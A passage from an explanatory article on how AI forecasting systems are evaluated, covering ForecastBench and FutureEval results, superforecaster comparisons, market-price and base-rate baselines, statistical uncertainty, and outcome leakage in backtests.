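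The comparison with superforecasters was also a backtest: the system answered after many of the outcomes were known and had to search as if it were still July 2024. A search for "Google stock price analysis" might return an article that reveals what the price later did, even if the search service is set to exclude newer articles. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked information in this way. They used another model to flag leaks, and removing everything it flagged worsened the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But when they checked 502 search records by hand, they found that the model had caught 16 leaks and missed 9, so some leaks must have survived the filter.

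In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus said it distrusted claims of parity based on backtests, though it thought this study had made the best attempt. The live test avoided leaks altogether, but it had only 64 questions and no superforecasters.

The fourth row compares the system with market prices, a strong benchmark. Alur and colleagues took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that had closed in April and May 2025, and had the system forecast each one as of five different dates. The market price beat the system by 0.015.

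Combining the system's forecasts with the market's still improved on the market alone. Alur and colleagues found that the mixture with the best Brier score gave the market a weight of 67% and the system 33%. It scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the market alone. If the market's forecast is 40% and the system's is 70%, this mixture's forecast is 50%. If the system's forecasts had only been a noisier version of the market's, their best weight would have been close to zero, but the 95% interval for that weight ran from 12% to 47%. That interval may be too narrow if it treats all 1,610 questions as independent, since there were only 322 separate outcomes.

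### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison between bots and people, a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Both sides answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, so the bots can't find the answers by searching. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus put 297 questions to 173 bots. One question was whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March 2026. Ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus answered 99 of the questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts.

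Metaculus then formed two teams. The bot team was the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is

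100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots say 70% and the professionals say 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or +41. A score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scores up to spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest season:

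| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

(The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.)

If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 would mean about 1% lower. The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The further change in summer could easily be chance (p = 0.78).

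The professionals were still ahead in all six seasons, and the summer interval is consistent with a true lead of several points. In spring they did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were further behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) than they were overall, because they did better than the professionals on numerical ones (+3.47). These subgroups are small, with 63 and 21 questions.

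### Individual bots and larger teams

Individual professionals have a clearer lead. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every bot, and the best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth. It gathers news from several search services in parallel and combines repeated forecasts, much like the AIA Forecaster. In summer, four professionals ranked above every bot and six were in the top ten, according to Wilson.

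These rankings use total points, which penalizes missed questions. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. Its average score per question would have put it fifth among the top 20, but an average over so few questions is uncertain.

Combining bots' forecasts closes some of the gap. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while most teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But larger teams did worse. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. A median cancels errors that differ from bot to bot, but when most of the bots are weak, it mostly reflects their forecasts. Good results for "the bots" therefore apply to a small group of strong ones, and a bot picked at random would probably do much worse.

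Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete on about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) wrote that this kind of result had changed his mind, because a year earlier he had thought that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with Preseen, and luck can greatly affect rankings based on fifty questions, but the standings are consistent with FutureEval.

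### ForecastBench

The claim about superforecasters rests mainly on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes its two types of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled in with regularly updated data, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each asks about several dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Market questions come from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The two types count equally towards the overall score.

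In July 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of these questions. The superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001), and the leading models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the median member of the public.

Since March 2026, the institute has reported results on a scale called the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

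Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Answering 50% every time gives an index of 50%, and perfect forecasts give 100%. The formula alone doesn't account for the base rate, so if one question in twenty turns out yes, a forecaster who always answers 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which converts to an index of 78%.

The superforecasters and the systems of 2026 answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty before it calculates the index. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed the adjustment for market questions. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, and the market prices on the day the forecasts were due scored 0.1003. The difference, −0.0173, is the superforecasters' adjusted score. Adding the market's average score over all rounds (0.0769 in August 2026) gives 0.0596, which corresponds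 to an index of 75.6%.

### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

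A high p-value means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. They may not rule out a moderate gap either, particularly with so few human forecasts on market questions. On those questions, Dominus reports an adjusted score of −0.0220 for Cassi (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and −0.0173 for the superforecasters (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi was the first system the institute had named as outranking superforecasters on market questions, but its lead was small and the intervals largely overlap.

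The institute cautioned that its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024 and that the statistical comparison with them becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but had published no results from it by early December.

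### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputes the claim. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are about how the test works, and most can be checked.

*Not So Fast* (Good Judgment, July 2026) makes the main objection to this view, which is that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts frozen in 2024. This does produce some odd figures. In April 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3%, against 75.8% for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6%, although they had made no new forecasts, because the average difficulty in the formula had risen. That rise didn't create the AI lead, because the formula adds the same number to everyone's score. In Brier scores, the best AI system went from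 0.020 behind the superforecasters in April to 0.005 ahead in August.

The freeze could still favour AI because people now have better tools too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which help from GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Superforecasters working in 2026 might therefore do better than they did in July 2024.

Good Judgment also says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the 2024 survey didn't show superforecasters at their best, because they had many questions and little time and didn't work in teams. About eight answered each question, whereas Good Judgment assigns at least 16 to even a basic client job, and they can update their forecasts as news arrives.

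Another objection is that the dataset questions suit a system that can look up years of figures and calculate how often something has happened, and that developers have known since 2024 what kind of questions to expect. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its clients, by contrast, ask about unfamiliar political situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly reproduce the market price.

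FutureEval answers the first objection but only part of the others. Its professionals make new forecasts every season on the same questions as the bots, and its question writers choose the questions by hand. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had led by a large margin in every quarterly tournament. That held up to Q2 2025, but results Metaculus published later in 2026 no longer support it. FutureEval can't show how bots compare with teams of superforecasters who discuss and update their forecasts, or how either does on questions that take years to resolve.

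Good Judgment says models haven't equalled superforecasters in its own client work, but it describes the sample as small and gives no scores. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so this comparison is weak evidence about forecasting in general.

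### How this fits with small gains over the base rate

The tests that showed parity with experts differ in almost every respect from those in which Li and colleagues found margins of 11% to 15%, which may explain the apparent conflict.

The evidence available to the model is probably the biggest difference. Li and colleagues gave their models only the wording of each question. The AIA Forecaster's live test shows how much evidence can matter, because it ran the same system on the same 64 questions with and without search. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, which is worse than the base rate, since a base-rate forecaster never scores worse than 0.25. With search, it scored 0.1002, which beats the base rate unless fewer than about 11% or more than about 89% of the markets resolved yes.

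Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because the AIA Forecaster ran on o3, which had an earlier knowledge cutoff than any Claude model in the Resolved Market Forecasting study. But newer models probably contributed to the bots' progress between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, along with better search and aggregation. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that in autumn 2025 the additions built around a model improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

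Combining several runs and recalibrating the result help less than search can. Together they improved the AIA Forecaster's score on ForecastBench by about 0.01. Li and colleagues did neither, but a gain of this size would not have made their models as accurate as expert forecasters.

A good raw Brier score may partly reflect a low base rate in the question set. If only 12% of the ForecastBench questions had turned out yes, a forecaster who gave every question a 12% probability would have scored about 0.106, slightly better than the full system's 0.1076.

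FutureEval and the claim that models match expert forecasters both compare AI with people, who don't always beat the base rate by much. On fair coin tosses, for example, a superforecaster, a well-calibrated bot and a forecaster using only the base rate would all give heads a 50% chance and get a Brier score of 0.25.

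## Which simple forecaster a model should have to beat

How good a model's forecasts look depends on what they are compared with. At the 2026 football World Cup, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 29% better than a forecaster who gives a win, a draw and a defeat equal chances, but 0.4% worse than the bookmakers' odds. These percentages are calculated from scores in Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*.

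When all the models answer the same questions, a harder baseline lowers their skill scores without changing their order, because the same baseline score is subtracted from each model's score. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench with the market price as the baseline. The choice of baseline still matters for deciding whether even the best model is worth using.

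### Always 50%

The weakest baseline answers 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. It requires no knowledge, not even of how often such questions turn out yes. Schoenegger and Park compared GPT-4 with it in 2023. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still used it in October 2025, reporting in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 achieved 60% of the possible improvement over this baseline and superforecasters achieved 68%.

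Those shares would be smaller if measured against the base rate. If 20% of the questions had turned out yes, the base-rate forecaster would have scored 0.16. GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 would then be 37% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score, and the superforecasters' 0.081 would be 49% of the way.

Some writers call the 50% forecast the "base rate". Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, for example, estimates that the best human forecasts improve on this "base rate" by 0.04 in sports and by 0.13 on Metaculus. Sports results may well be harder to predict, but part of the difference could come from how often the answer is yes in each set of questions. If only 22% of the answers are yes, forecasting 22% for every question improves on 50% by 0.078.

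### A base rate for each category

A model can beat the pooled base rate just by recognizing what kind of question it has been asked. Suppose a test has 100 questions about politics, 10 of which turn out yes, and 100 about sports matches, 50 of which turn out yes. The pooled base rate is 30%. A model that gives 15% to every political question and 45% to every sports question beats that base rate, even though it doesn't distinguish one election from another or one match from another.

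| Forecaster | Politics | Sport | Brier score | Skill against pooled rate | Skill against category rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −19% | −47% |
| Pooled base rate | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0% | −24% |
| Model | 15% | 45% | 0.1725 | 18% | −1% |
| Category base rates | 10% | 50% | 0.17 | 19% | 0% |

All of the model's apparent skill comes from the fact that political questions turn out yes less often than sports questions. Its skill score against the pooled rate is 18%, higher than any Claude model's in the Resolved Market Forecasting study, and its AUC is 0.74, which would normally suggest a fair ability to rank events. A forecaster that always gave each category's own yes rate would do slightly better.

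The Claude models may have done more than this, but we would need the yes rate for each category to tell how much of their lead would remain in the harder comparison.

The categories have no natural limit to how narrow they can be. "Sport" could become "football", then "football matches in which the home team leads the league", until the baseline is itself a forecasting model. A reasonable compromise is to use labels that existed before the test, such as the website a question came from or the template that generated it.

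### Base rates computed with hindsight

Taking the base rate from the test's own outcomes, as most studies do, makes it slightly too hard to beat. If every question has the same chance b of a yes, a forecaster who knows b scores b(1 − b) on average. The rate observed in a set of n questions scores

b(1 − b) × (1 − 1/n)

because it fits the luck of that particular set. The advantage is therefore b(1 − b) ÷ n. With a 40% chance of yes, it works out as follows:

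| Questions | Advantage in Brier score | Share of the baseline's score |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.0104 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 0.0008 | 0.3% |
| 1,500 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |

The advantage matters in a tournament of 23 questions, like the one GPT-4 entered in 2023, but is negligible in one of 1,500. A forecaster who has to estimate the rate from earlier questions does slightly worse still, by b(1 − b) divided by the number of those questions.

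A bigger difficulty is that the rate may change. Expecting a rate that is off by d adds d² to the score. On KalshiBench, where 40% of the questions turned out yes, a forecaster who expected 30% would have scored 0.251 instead of 0.241, which would have widened Claude Opus 4.5's lead from 0.014 to 0.024. Errors of ten points are easy to make, since the question sets described so far had yes rates between 17% and 62%.

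Hindsight gives the baseline a larger advantage when there is a separate rate for each category. With ten categories the advantage is about ten times as large, or 0.008 on 300 questions, which is more than half of Claude's lead. If every question had its own category, the baseline would be perfect. Category rates should therefore come from earlier questions, with the rates for small categories moved towards the pooled rate.

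### "Nothing changes" and time-series rules

Many questions ask whether something will change, and it usually doesn't. One ForecastBench question from September 2025 asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later. A forecaster who assumes that records stand would have said almost 100%, or almost 0% if the question had asked whether someone would break the record. The base rate gives the same forecast for both wordings.

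For numerical questions, the equivalent rule starts from the latest figure and assumes it will vary as much as it usually does. Suppose the S&P 500 stands at 6,000 and its daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, or 60 points. Over two days the standard deviation is 60 × √2, or about 85 points. To close above 6,050, the index would have to rise by more than 0.59 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 28% under a normal distribution. The model in the share-index example at the start had to guess where the index stood, so it could not have used this rule.

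The rule helps little when the threshold is the latest figure itself, as in a question about whether expected inflation will have risen in three months, because it then gives about 50% unless the series has a trend. Counts of events are easier to forecast when busy months tend to follow busy months. One ForecastBench question was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average over the past year, and the most recent month's count would probably help predict the answer.

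Some neural networks, such as Chronos and TimesFM, are built specifically to forecast time series. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends them as baselines because they are strong and much smaller than leading language models. It finds limited evidence that adding a language model improves on them, and notes that language models given only a prompt can be less accurate than statistical baselines.

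In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ForecastBench leaderboard that scores only dataset questions. These questions suit systems that can look up past figures, which a simple statistical program can also do. Such a program may forecast exchange rates better than superforecasters do, so beating the superforecasters doesn't show that a language model was needed.

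A comparison with a time-series rule is fair only if both sides have the same data. ForecastBench gives models the current value for each dataset question, but the rule also needs enough history to estimate how much the value usually moves. A system with search can look up that history, while a model without tools has to rely on what it learned in training.

### How large a lead has to be

A lead over any baseline could be luck if there are too few questions. In the Resolved Market Forecasting study, the 95% intervals extend about 0.010 either side of each model's score on 1,502 questions. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so on 300 similar questions the interval would extend

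0.010 × √(1,502 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.022

either side. Claude's lead on KalshiBench, which has 300 questions, was only 0.014. ForecastBench's intervals follow the same rule. In the results that Karger and colleagues published in 2024, they extend about 0.020 either side on 498 forecasts and 0.006 on 6,389.

Each of these intervals describes one forecaster's score. Comparing two forecasters requires an interval for the difference between their scores on each question, because both are scored on the same outcomes and some of the luck cancels out. In the 2024 study, the superforecasters scored 0.096 (interval 0.076 to 0.116) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122 (interval 0.099 to 0.146). The intervals overlap, but a test of the paired differences gave a p-value below 0.001.

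Pairing doesn't always help this much, because the interval widens as the model's forecasts move further from the base rate. When a model gives probability p and the base rate is b, changing the outcome from no to yes changes the difference between their squared errors by 2 × |p − b|. With a base rate of 40%, that change is 0.02 for a forecast of 41% and 1 for a forecast of 90%. With 300 questions and the same base rate, the 95% interval for the average difference is roughly ±0.011 if the model's forecasts are typically 10 points from the base rate, and ±0.028 if they are typically 25 points away.

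Claude's average confidence of 74% on KalshiBench suggests that its forecasts were closer to 25 points away. If so, its lead could easily be due to chance. Distinguishing a lead of 0.014 from chance would take about 1,200 questions, and more if the questions are related.

Related questions are common. The 498 forecasts in the 2024 study came from 200 questions because each dataset question had several dates. A forecast that is wrong after 30 days is often wrong after 90. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster could exploit such connections. Suppose 100 questions all depend on the same election, which either side is equally likely to win. Answering 50% to each gives a score of 0.25. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers 90% or 10% to match will score 0.01 if the pick is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The expected score is 0.41, which is worse than 0.25, but the forecaster has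 an even chance of topping the leaderboard.

### The market price on ForecastBench

When people are already betting on a question, anyone who wants a probability can look up the price. A model is useful on such a question only if it improves on that price, or on a combination of the price and other forecasts. Each of ForecastBench's market questions comes with the price from the day the question set was created, ten days before forecasts are due. The institute runs its own baseline models on these questions with and without this price in the prompt.

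In August 2026 Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, analysed 423,396 resolved market forecasts from the institute's public data. The table gives the results on the Brier Index, where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 | 0.102 |
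| The price in the prompt, unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, the typical baseline model barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. It probably lost to the base rate, which scores better than the model's 0.235 unless between 38% and 62% of the questions turn out yes. With the price, the models did much better, but on average their adjustments made their forecasts worse than the price itself.

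The averages are Dominus's own calculations, but the institute's publications support the general pattern. Bastani and colleagues confirm that one of its leaderboards supplies market prices and the other doesn't. Karger and colleagues found that, with the same type of prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.107 on market questions when given the price and 0.133 without it. For that same round, Vaticinus Research compared 46 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompt included the price. Including the price improved the score in all 17 model families, typically by 0.033.

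These gains are much smaller than the gap of 0.13 between Dominus's two medians. One reason may be that Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on open questions against the latest market price, which rewards staying close to the market, whereas Dominus used only resolved questions. That can't explain the smaller gain that Vaticinus Research found, since it also used resolved questions. The benefit of seeing the price seems to vary widely between rounds and models. Some results were also better than the median of 51.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 0.133 without the price, for example, converts to an index of 63.5.

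Dominus then compared 527 entries with the price, including systems from outside developers. With so many tests, some entries would appear to beat the price by luck, so Dominus applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

The scores in the test use the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price forecasters were shown, although Dominus calls it the price they were shown. The newer price was more accurate by 0.0076, so a system that copied the price in its prompt might be among the 442. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 (75%) did no better than the price shown, although that count doesn't allow for sampling error.

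Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the price if we ignore the other 525 tests, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that ignoring those tests is fair because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it ranked high on much the same data.

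The mix of questions also affects how close models come to the market. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where a forecast can be only slightly better than the price but much worse. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%, so a test made up of such questions would make the models look better.

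### What models add to the price

A model's forecasts could be less accurate than the market's and still contain information that the market price doesn't. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, tested this by fitting two logistic regressions to the outcomes, one using only the market price and the other using both the price and the model's forecast. If the forecast adds information, the second regression should give higher probabilities to what happened.

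In the institute's own runs of leading models, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 series, adding the model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by only about 0.1%, after correcting for the improvement that any extra variable produces by chance. This gain did not grow between July 2024 and May 2026. The gain was about 10% for individual superforecasters.

The human figure comes from a single round. On the same 56 questions, people were still ahead of the models, but the interval for the gap ran from almost zero to twice the estimate. The result for the models is much firmer because it uses 370,972 forecasts, but it mostly describes models without live search. Systems from outside developers, some of which search the web, added more, but that advantage almost disappeared without their best round. Alur and colleagues did improve on market prices by combining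 them with forecasts from the AIA Forecaster, which also searches.

### Why a forecast close to the price may not be a copy

Bastani and colleagues found strong evidence that GPT-4.5 copied the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and the median difference was half a percentage point. On 26 of 122 questions, the forecast matched the price exactly, which is hard to explain except by copying.

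A high correlation is much weaker evidence. If a share in "yes" is priced at 2% because the deadline is tomorrow and nothing has happened, any competent forecaster will give a number close to 2%. With half the questions priced near 0% or 100%, good forecasters who never look at the market will still agree with it most of the time. Dominus found 77 sets of forecasts whose correlation with the market price was above 0.95, but that alone can't show how many of them used the price.

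A forecaster who looks at the market price may also have good reasons for staying near it. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecast of 36% from that person would look like a copy, even though they had considered the question and found no reason to disagree.

Outside developers don't publish their prompts, so a forecast near the market price could come from the price in the question set, a newer price found by searching, or independent research. A better test is to withhold the price and block access to betting sites, then see how much the forecasts change and how much accuracy they lose.

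### Bookmakers at the World Cup

Betting odds are a similarly demanding baseline, but researchers have to remove the bookmaker's margin to turn them into probabilities. For example, if the odds on a win, a draw and a defeat are 1.73, 3.81 and 4.76, dividing 1 by each gives 58%, 26% and 21%. These add up to 105% because of the margin, so dividing each by 1.05 gives probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20%.

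Ding and colleagues had four assistants use web search to forecast each of the 104 World Cup matches about 24 hours before kickoff. On the three-outcome version of the Brier score, bookmakers scored 0.4688. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.4705, Grok 0.4706, GPT-5.5 0.4729 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4828. Giving each outcome a one-in-three chance would have scored 0.667.

No model beat the bookmakers, but Claude trailed them by only 0.0017, a gap far too small to establish with 104 matches. The bookmakers' score is also uncertain. For the knockout matches, Ding and colleagues used opening odds, which bookmakers set before the latest team news. LLM-SoccerArena, which covered the same tournament, gave the bookmakers' closing odds a score of 0.498. The two studies' scores for the bookmakers differ by 0.029, more than the gap between the bookmakers and any of the four models. Both studies support the conclusion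 that the best models forecast about as well as the odds, but neither shows which was ahead.

The models' probabilities for the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the bookmakers', and all four models favoured the same result in 92% of matches. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast and Gemini in only 12%, yet Gemini's probabilities were very close to the market's. Gemini may have used the odds without mentioning them, or reached similar probabilities from the teams' form and players.

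Each model could also bet up to 100 virtual dollars per match. Betting $100 on the bookmakers' favourite every time would have made $1,041, more than any model made. Grok came closest with $650, and because it staked less, its rate of return was about the same as from betting on every favourite. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini lost money on their bets against the favourite. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that such bets were unprofitable for all four models, but Grok made a 33% return on its five.

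All four models appeared underconfident, because the results to which they gave the highest probabilities happened more often than they predicted. But the bookmakers' odds appeared underconfident too, as favourites with about a 62% chance won 78% of the time. The models' apparent underconfidence may therefore have been luck, because a tournament with so few upsets would make any sensible forecaster look underconfident.

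### Outcomes that leak into tests on past questions

The World Cup studies and ForecastBench collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, but many other studies use backtests on past events. If information about the outcomes leaks into a backtest, it improves the model's score but not the base-rate forecaster's. Suppose a model forecasts no better than the base rate, which scores 0.20, but the outcomes of 10% of the questions have leaked and it answers those perfectly. Its overall score will be 0.18, which gives it a skill score of 10%.

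Testing a model only on questions that have already been settled can reveal the outcomes, even if they are absent from its training data. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question was already settled in 2025, the answer had to be no. Similarly, a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could be settled by early 2024 only if the answer was yes.

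Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions published by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another set were trivial for the same reason. Calculating a separate base rate for questions with distant deadlines would reveal the problem, since nearly all of those in the set would have the same answer. Paleka and colleagues suggest including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

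Questions written after the event create a different bias, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One set generated from news articles asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this in advance, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use such clues to answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set correctly. Such a classifier is a useful baseline for any backtest, because a language model that does no better may be relying on the same clues.

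Date limits on searches don't reliably prevent leaks, as the AIA Forecaster's backtest showed. A page may keep its original date after an update, or show recent headlines beside an old article. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize awarded to Nihon Hidankyo that October. The ranking of results can also reveal later events, even after articles that mention those events are filtered out. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology were prominent, although the institute became widely known only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

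A model's claim not to know an outcome is also poor evidence that it hasn't seen it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its training cutoff as October 2023 and said it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly said that the two had met on 15 November. This example isn't conclusive, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting and the model may have guessed the date.

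Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, but some models learn about later events from the feedback used to refine them. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing models only on events at least a few months after the stated cutoff. Using only events after a model's release is safer still, provided the developer doesn't add recent facts to the instructions that accompany every conversation. Anthropic's instructions for a version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly included Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration.

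## Whether models use the evidence they are given

A Brier score combines every kind of mistake into one number. Suppose the published evidence on a question supports a forecast of 80%, but a model gives 60%. The model may have missed an important article, read it but given it too little weight, or weighed everything well and then stated the wrong number. The expected score is worse by (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04, in each case, but better search would help only in the first.

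To tell these failures apart, researchers need to change the evidence while keeping the question the same, and to know how far the forecast should move. That distance is hard to establish, because most tests show only which way the forecast should move.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked 15 model configurations how likely a conclusion was before and after one new sentence. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. In every configuration, from small open-weight models to GPT-6.1 Sol, the probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. But the test items specify only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, so we can't tell whether the models moved by the right amount.

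Jhang describes an earlier study, EvolveCast, which had models forecast real questions from Metaculus before and after reading a news item. EvolveCast concluded that models changed their forecasts too little, but it did not directly compare the size of their changes with that of changes in human forecasts.

### Evidence the model doesn't have

Researchers can measure how much missing evidence worsens forecasts by running one system on the same questions with and without search, as Alur and colleagues did with the AIA Forecaster. They can also look at what the articles in a prompt contain.

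In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to forecast. The model answers questions that need a short answer rather than a yes or no, such as which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge, and gives the probability that its answer is correct. Most prompts include several news articles.

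The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when none did. Part of this gap may exist because a question is easier when its likely answer is already in the news. A stricter test would add the answer to the articles for some questions and remove it for others. Still, the model's high accuracy when an article mentioned the answer suggests that many of its errors came from missing information.

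### Adding news to the prompt

In a study from November 2025, Karkar and Chopra tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions, 25 in each of six categories. They tested the models first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. They found the snippets by searching for the text of the question and removed any published after the question was written.

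| Category | Correct answers, average of four models (without → with news) | GPT-5 Brier score | Claude 3.7 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% → 59% | 0.26 → 0.23 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| Sports | 52% → 59% | 0.28 → 0.23 | 0.28 → 0.22 |
| Politics | 67% → 68% | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Geopolitics | 85% → 80% | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.12 → 0.15 |
| Technology | 68% → 58% | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.29 |
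| Entertainment | 63% → 49% | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.23 → 0.27 |

News improved average accuracy on finance and sports and reduced it on technology and entertainment. Accuracy across all six categories hardly changed, at 64% without news and 62% with it. GPT-5's average Brier score improved from 0.228 to 0.212, while Claude's worsened from 0.235 to 0.250.

The table leaves out the other two models' Brier scores because some of the published figures can't be right. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions correctly but has a Brier score of 0.40. The worst possible score with 22 correct answers is about 0.34, which would require being barely over 50% confident in every correct answer and certain of every wrong one. The cause may be the mistake described earlier, in which confidence in "no" is scored as the probability of "yes".

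The differences between categories are also uncertain, since one changed answer moves a model's accuracy in a category by four points. In entertainment, DeepSeek-R1's number of correct answers fell from 17 to 10, but GPT-5's rose from 13 to 14.

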